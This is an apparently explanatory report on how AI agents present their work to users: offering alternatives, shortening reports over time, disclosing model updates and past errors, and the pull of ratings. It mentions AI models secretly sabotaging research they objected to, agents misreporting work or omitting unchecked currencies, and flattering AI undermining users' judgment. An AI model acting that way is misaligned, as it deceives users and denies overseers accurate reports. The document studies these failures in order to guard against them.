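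Showing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average. It also made them take about 138 seconds longer and report somewhat more mental effort. Few people thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six of 48 named a specific change to the statistical model or variables.

This is good evidence that alternatives reduce dependence on a single result, but the size of the effect may differ in practice. The single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine, so people who saw it had more to gain from seeing others than they usually would. The researchers also removed some very high and low scores without having planned to. Human experts designed the alternatives, whereas an agent might offer bad ones or leave out the best.

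Nine analyses did not clearly work better than three, although the comparison was too small to rule out a modest difference. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 combinations, which is too many for an agent to show, but it could show which decisions change the result. The farming cooperative's board needs to know if the program looks worthwhile under one definition of productivity but not the other, but it probably doesn't need an account of choices that make no difference.

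An agent can also raise alternatives while it is working. In the study by Pu and colleagues, 16 people built small web tools or made short videos, once with the assistant that pointed out the agent's decisions and once without it. Their median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of was 6 out of 7 with the assistant and 4 without it. Six people noticed unwanted decisions before the run finished. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5, partly because people had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing.

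Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest giving the best case for each option or asking for the user's view first, but their trial tested neither. The nearest evidence on presenting both sides comes from experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which showing people arguments for two possible answers made them agree with the AI less often but did not make them more accurate. For a judgment call with no right answer, less automatic agreement may be good in itself.

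Asking the user first gives only limited protection if the agent then argues against the answer, because analysts in the trial often changed their minds when this happened. Simply agreeing is also risky. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) cites findings that AI that flatters people makes them less willing to consider alternatives and more confident in what they already believe. After the user answers, the agent should still give the strongest consideration on the other side, then leave the decision to the user.

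*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) gives a reason not to press people for a decision. In a randomized trial of an agent that guided people through reflection, asking participants to decide was the only agent behavior linked to a worse outcome. People who answered the same questions in a written journal did not have this problem. The paper recommends asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. Reflection is very different from invoicing, but a report can easily follow the same advice by offering to hold back the 40 invoices.

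### How reports should change over time

An experienced user needs fewer explanations than a new one. After ten migrations, the user knows what a batch is, so explaining it again makes the report slower to read. By then the user probably also checks the work less.

But if reports get shorter as the user gains experience, they could leave out a new kind of failure just when the user has stopped looking for one. The agent may have handled ten migrations well because every old invoice had a currency. It is safer to shorten explanations of familiar things and explain anything new in full. The eleventh report could then be two lines long if nothing unusual had happened, but the first invoice with a blank currency would still go at the top of the report.

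This depends on the agent recognizing what is new, so occasional full reports would be a useful backup, but on their own they would reveal errors slowly. Suppose an update causes an error in one job in ten, short reports leave the error out, and the user gets a full report on a random tenth of jobs. Even if the user spots the error whenever a full report covers it, finding it will take 100 jobs on average, or 20 weeks at five jobs a week, and about ten jobs will have gone wrong by then. If the user instead gets full reports on the first ten jobs after every update, there is a 65 percent chance of finding the error within two weeks.

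After an update, the report should therefore make clear that the old record may no longer apply:

> This is the first migration since the agent's model changed on March 3. The success rates below are from the previous model. Staff have not yet checked any missing values that the new model filled in.

The product probably has to supply the date and the figures, since an agent may not know that its own model has changed. After an error, the agent should say in its next relevant report what went wrong and what has changed since. Experiments on trust repair suggest that this works better when the user is about to decide than straight after the mistake. The agent should keep mentioning the error in its reports until someone has checked that the change worked.

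### Honesty and developers' guidance

None of this helps if the agent misreports its work, as some agents have done. Anthropic describes tests in which AI models that objected to an experiment secretly sabotaged the research. An agent that can mislead people in its report can also mislead them in its log.

Software should therefore supply as many of the facts as possible. A program can count the invoices, list the changed files and copy the test results into the report without relying on the agent's account. It could also have listed every record whose currency field was blank before and filled in afterward. The agent would still have to explain why it chose dollars, but it could not leave the 40 invoices out of the report.

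The first invoicing report shows that an agent can also mislead without stating anything false. Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, which include being honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. The constitution adds that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. The first report falls short of these standards because it never mentions that the agent did not check the currencies.

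OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. These values support telling the user about the currencies, but the model still has to decide how prominently to mention them.

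Honesty is also not enough when an agent presents a judgment call. The agent in the trial of analysts argued honestly, and its preferences still determined most of the choices. To respect human agency, an agent has to take care in choosing which options to describe and which one to argue for.

### Reports that users like

Developers often learn what users want from ratings, but ratings can reward the wrong report. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI was undermining people's own judgment. Users tended to rate conversations with these signs more favorably than others. The study covered ordinary conversations, not agents' reports, but users might well also favor a report that makes a difficult decision for them.

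Some of the experiments on AI advice point the same way, because people preferred the versions that led them to accept more wrong answers.

This conflict does not always arise, however. Two thirds of the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study preferred seeing several analyses, although it took more time and effort. Nearly all the researchers who tried *Atlas* preferred it to the plain log. People seem willing to do some extra thinking when the interface makes it easier and the question interests them. But both groups knew they were in a study, and an accountant with ten minutes before a meeting might be less willing.

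Ratings also depend on when the user gives them. When the invoicing report arrives, the first version looks like good news and the second looks like more work. A month later, after the customer in Germany has complained, the user can better judge which was more helpful. A developer that wants to use ratings to improve reports should therefore ask again once errors have had time to show up. It should also check a sample of the jobs itself, because some users will never find out about the errors.
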